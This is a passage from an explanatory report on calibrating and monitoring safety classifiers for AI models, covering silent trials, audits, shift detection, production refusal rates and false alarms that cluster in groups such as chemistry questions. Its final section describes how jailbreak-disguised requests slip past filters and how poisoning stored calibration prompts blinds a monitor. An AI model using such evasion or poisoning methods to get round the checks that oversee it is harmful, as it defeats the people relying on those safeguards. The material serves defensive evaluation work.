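A silent trial, often called a shadow deployment, is the most direct test of a threshold. The classifier scores live traffic and records its alarms but doesn't block anything. Any existing protection should stay on during the trial.

The trial is useful even before anyone labels a case. For example, if harm is rare but the threshold of 0.41 flags 160 of 1,000 live cases, the team will know that something is wrong.

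Learning what the alarms are worth requires labels, and the team should audit random samples of both alarms and non-alarms. Take the earlier example of 10,000 cases with 300 alarms, of which an estimated 60 are real. The detection rate depends on how much harm is hidden among the 9,700 cases that passed:

| Random non-alarms reviewed, none harmful | Upper bound on missed harmful cases | Lowest plausible detection rate |
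|---|---|---|
| 30 | 922 | 6% |
| 300 | 96 | 38% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 86% |

(The bounds have 95% confidence and treat the 60 as exact.) A small audit of non-alarms can therefore reveal a very high miss rate, but it can't confirm a low one. Reviewers can make the audit more informative by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, as long as they weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

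After launch, a team can monitor the scores for changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested an automatic shift detector on four safety classifiers. It detected 91.5% of the shifts and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the streams that had no shift. But scores can shift without harming the threshold. Shire and Kim found that a general statistical test for changed scores caught 97% of the damaging changes but also flagged almost half of the harmless ones. Counting how many stored harmless prompts now exceeded the threshold caught 94% of the damaging changes and flagged only 11% of the harmless ones. A team should monitor the rate it has promised to limit, and investigate further when a general shift detector raises an alarm.

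### What developers report from production

Of the developers covered here, Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe classifiers that block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the thresholds of three successive systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, though in the third, which has two stages, this applied to the second stage on its own. On production traffic, the refusal rates were 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036%.

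Public chat data thus led to higher thresholds than necessary here, the reverse of what Tehabsim and colleagues found with Dolly. Anthropic could have lowered them somewhat and still refused no more than 0.1% of production traffic.

The final system ran silently on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and flagged 0.05% of it. A probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In the earlier two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks and the second to limit refusals. Small teams could also use each stage to limit a different error.

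*SIRF* (2026) describes a content-moderation model that has run in production for several months. The model uses separate, very conservative cut-offs for each class to escalate clear violations and release clearly innocent cases. Undecided cases stay with the older system and never trigger automatic action. The paper doesn't report exact thresholds or confidence intervals, so it is more useful as an example of the practice than as a measurement of it.

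Kramár and colleagues, who worked on probes for Gemini at Google, are more cautious about transfer. They conclude that shifts in the data remain a difficult problem for both probes and language-model classifiers.

### Rates within groups

A classifier with a low overall refusal rate can still block one group of requests heavily, as in the earlier example of a single language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic for an earlier version of Anthropic's system. Yet the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one. If questions like those in GPQA made up one in 1,000 requests, these errors would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate, too little to notice. Larger classifiers flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of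 robustness, which suggests that the errors occur partly because the classifiers can't reliably tell hard chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

Gao found a similar concentration of false alarms. At the 5% limit, a monitor that reads only text raised two false alarms in 75 harmless cases, both among the 14 cases set in the workplace chat tool Slack. The false-alarm rate was therefore 2.7% overall and 14.3% for Slack. With only 14 Slack cases, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 1.8% to 42.8%, so the result is a reason to collect more Slack cases but doesn't prove there is a problem.

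A team that can't certify a limit for every group can list the groups most likely to score high, such as nurses, chemists, security researchers and speakers of less common languages, and label 20 or 30 harmless requests from each during the silent trial. If the threshold flags 8 of 20 harmless requests from one group, the team can see the problem without a certified limit.

### Attackers who adapt

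Attackers can keep changing a request until it gets past the classifier, so future attacks are not exchangeable with the harmful examples in the calibration set. A detection rate measured on past attacks, or a guaranteed limit on misses, therefore applies only if attackers behave as before. The limit on false positives is unaffected, because ordinary users don't choose their words to suit a classifier.

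The attacks that succeed may also be the ones that score lowest. Luo, Deng and colleagues compared 100 harmful requests in plain form with the same requests disguised by known jailbreak methods. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 5% of the plain requests and 27% of the disguised ones. At the threshold with a 5.7% false-positive rate, their filter blocked 42.5% of the disguised requests that would have failed anyway, but only 14.8% of those that worked. Testing a threshold on harmful requests that don't fool the model can therefore overstate how well it protects.

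Attackers can also exploit recalibration if they can influence the examples. Shire and Kim replaced 10 of 1,000 stored harmless prompts with high-scoring harmful ones and reset the threshold to flag 1%. The monitor then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. A team should restrict who can edit its stored prompts and review the highest-scoring ones before each reset. It should also keep a few dozen labeled harmful prompts private, because a sharp drop in how many the monitor catches can reveal tampering that harmless prompts do not.

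Developers measure resistance to adaptive attackers by hiring people to attack the system. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking their final system and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours. These figures indicate how much effort an attack takes, but they can't be converted into a detection rate. If testers on a small budget find nothing, that is only weak evidence that an attacker with more time would also fail.
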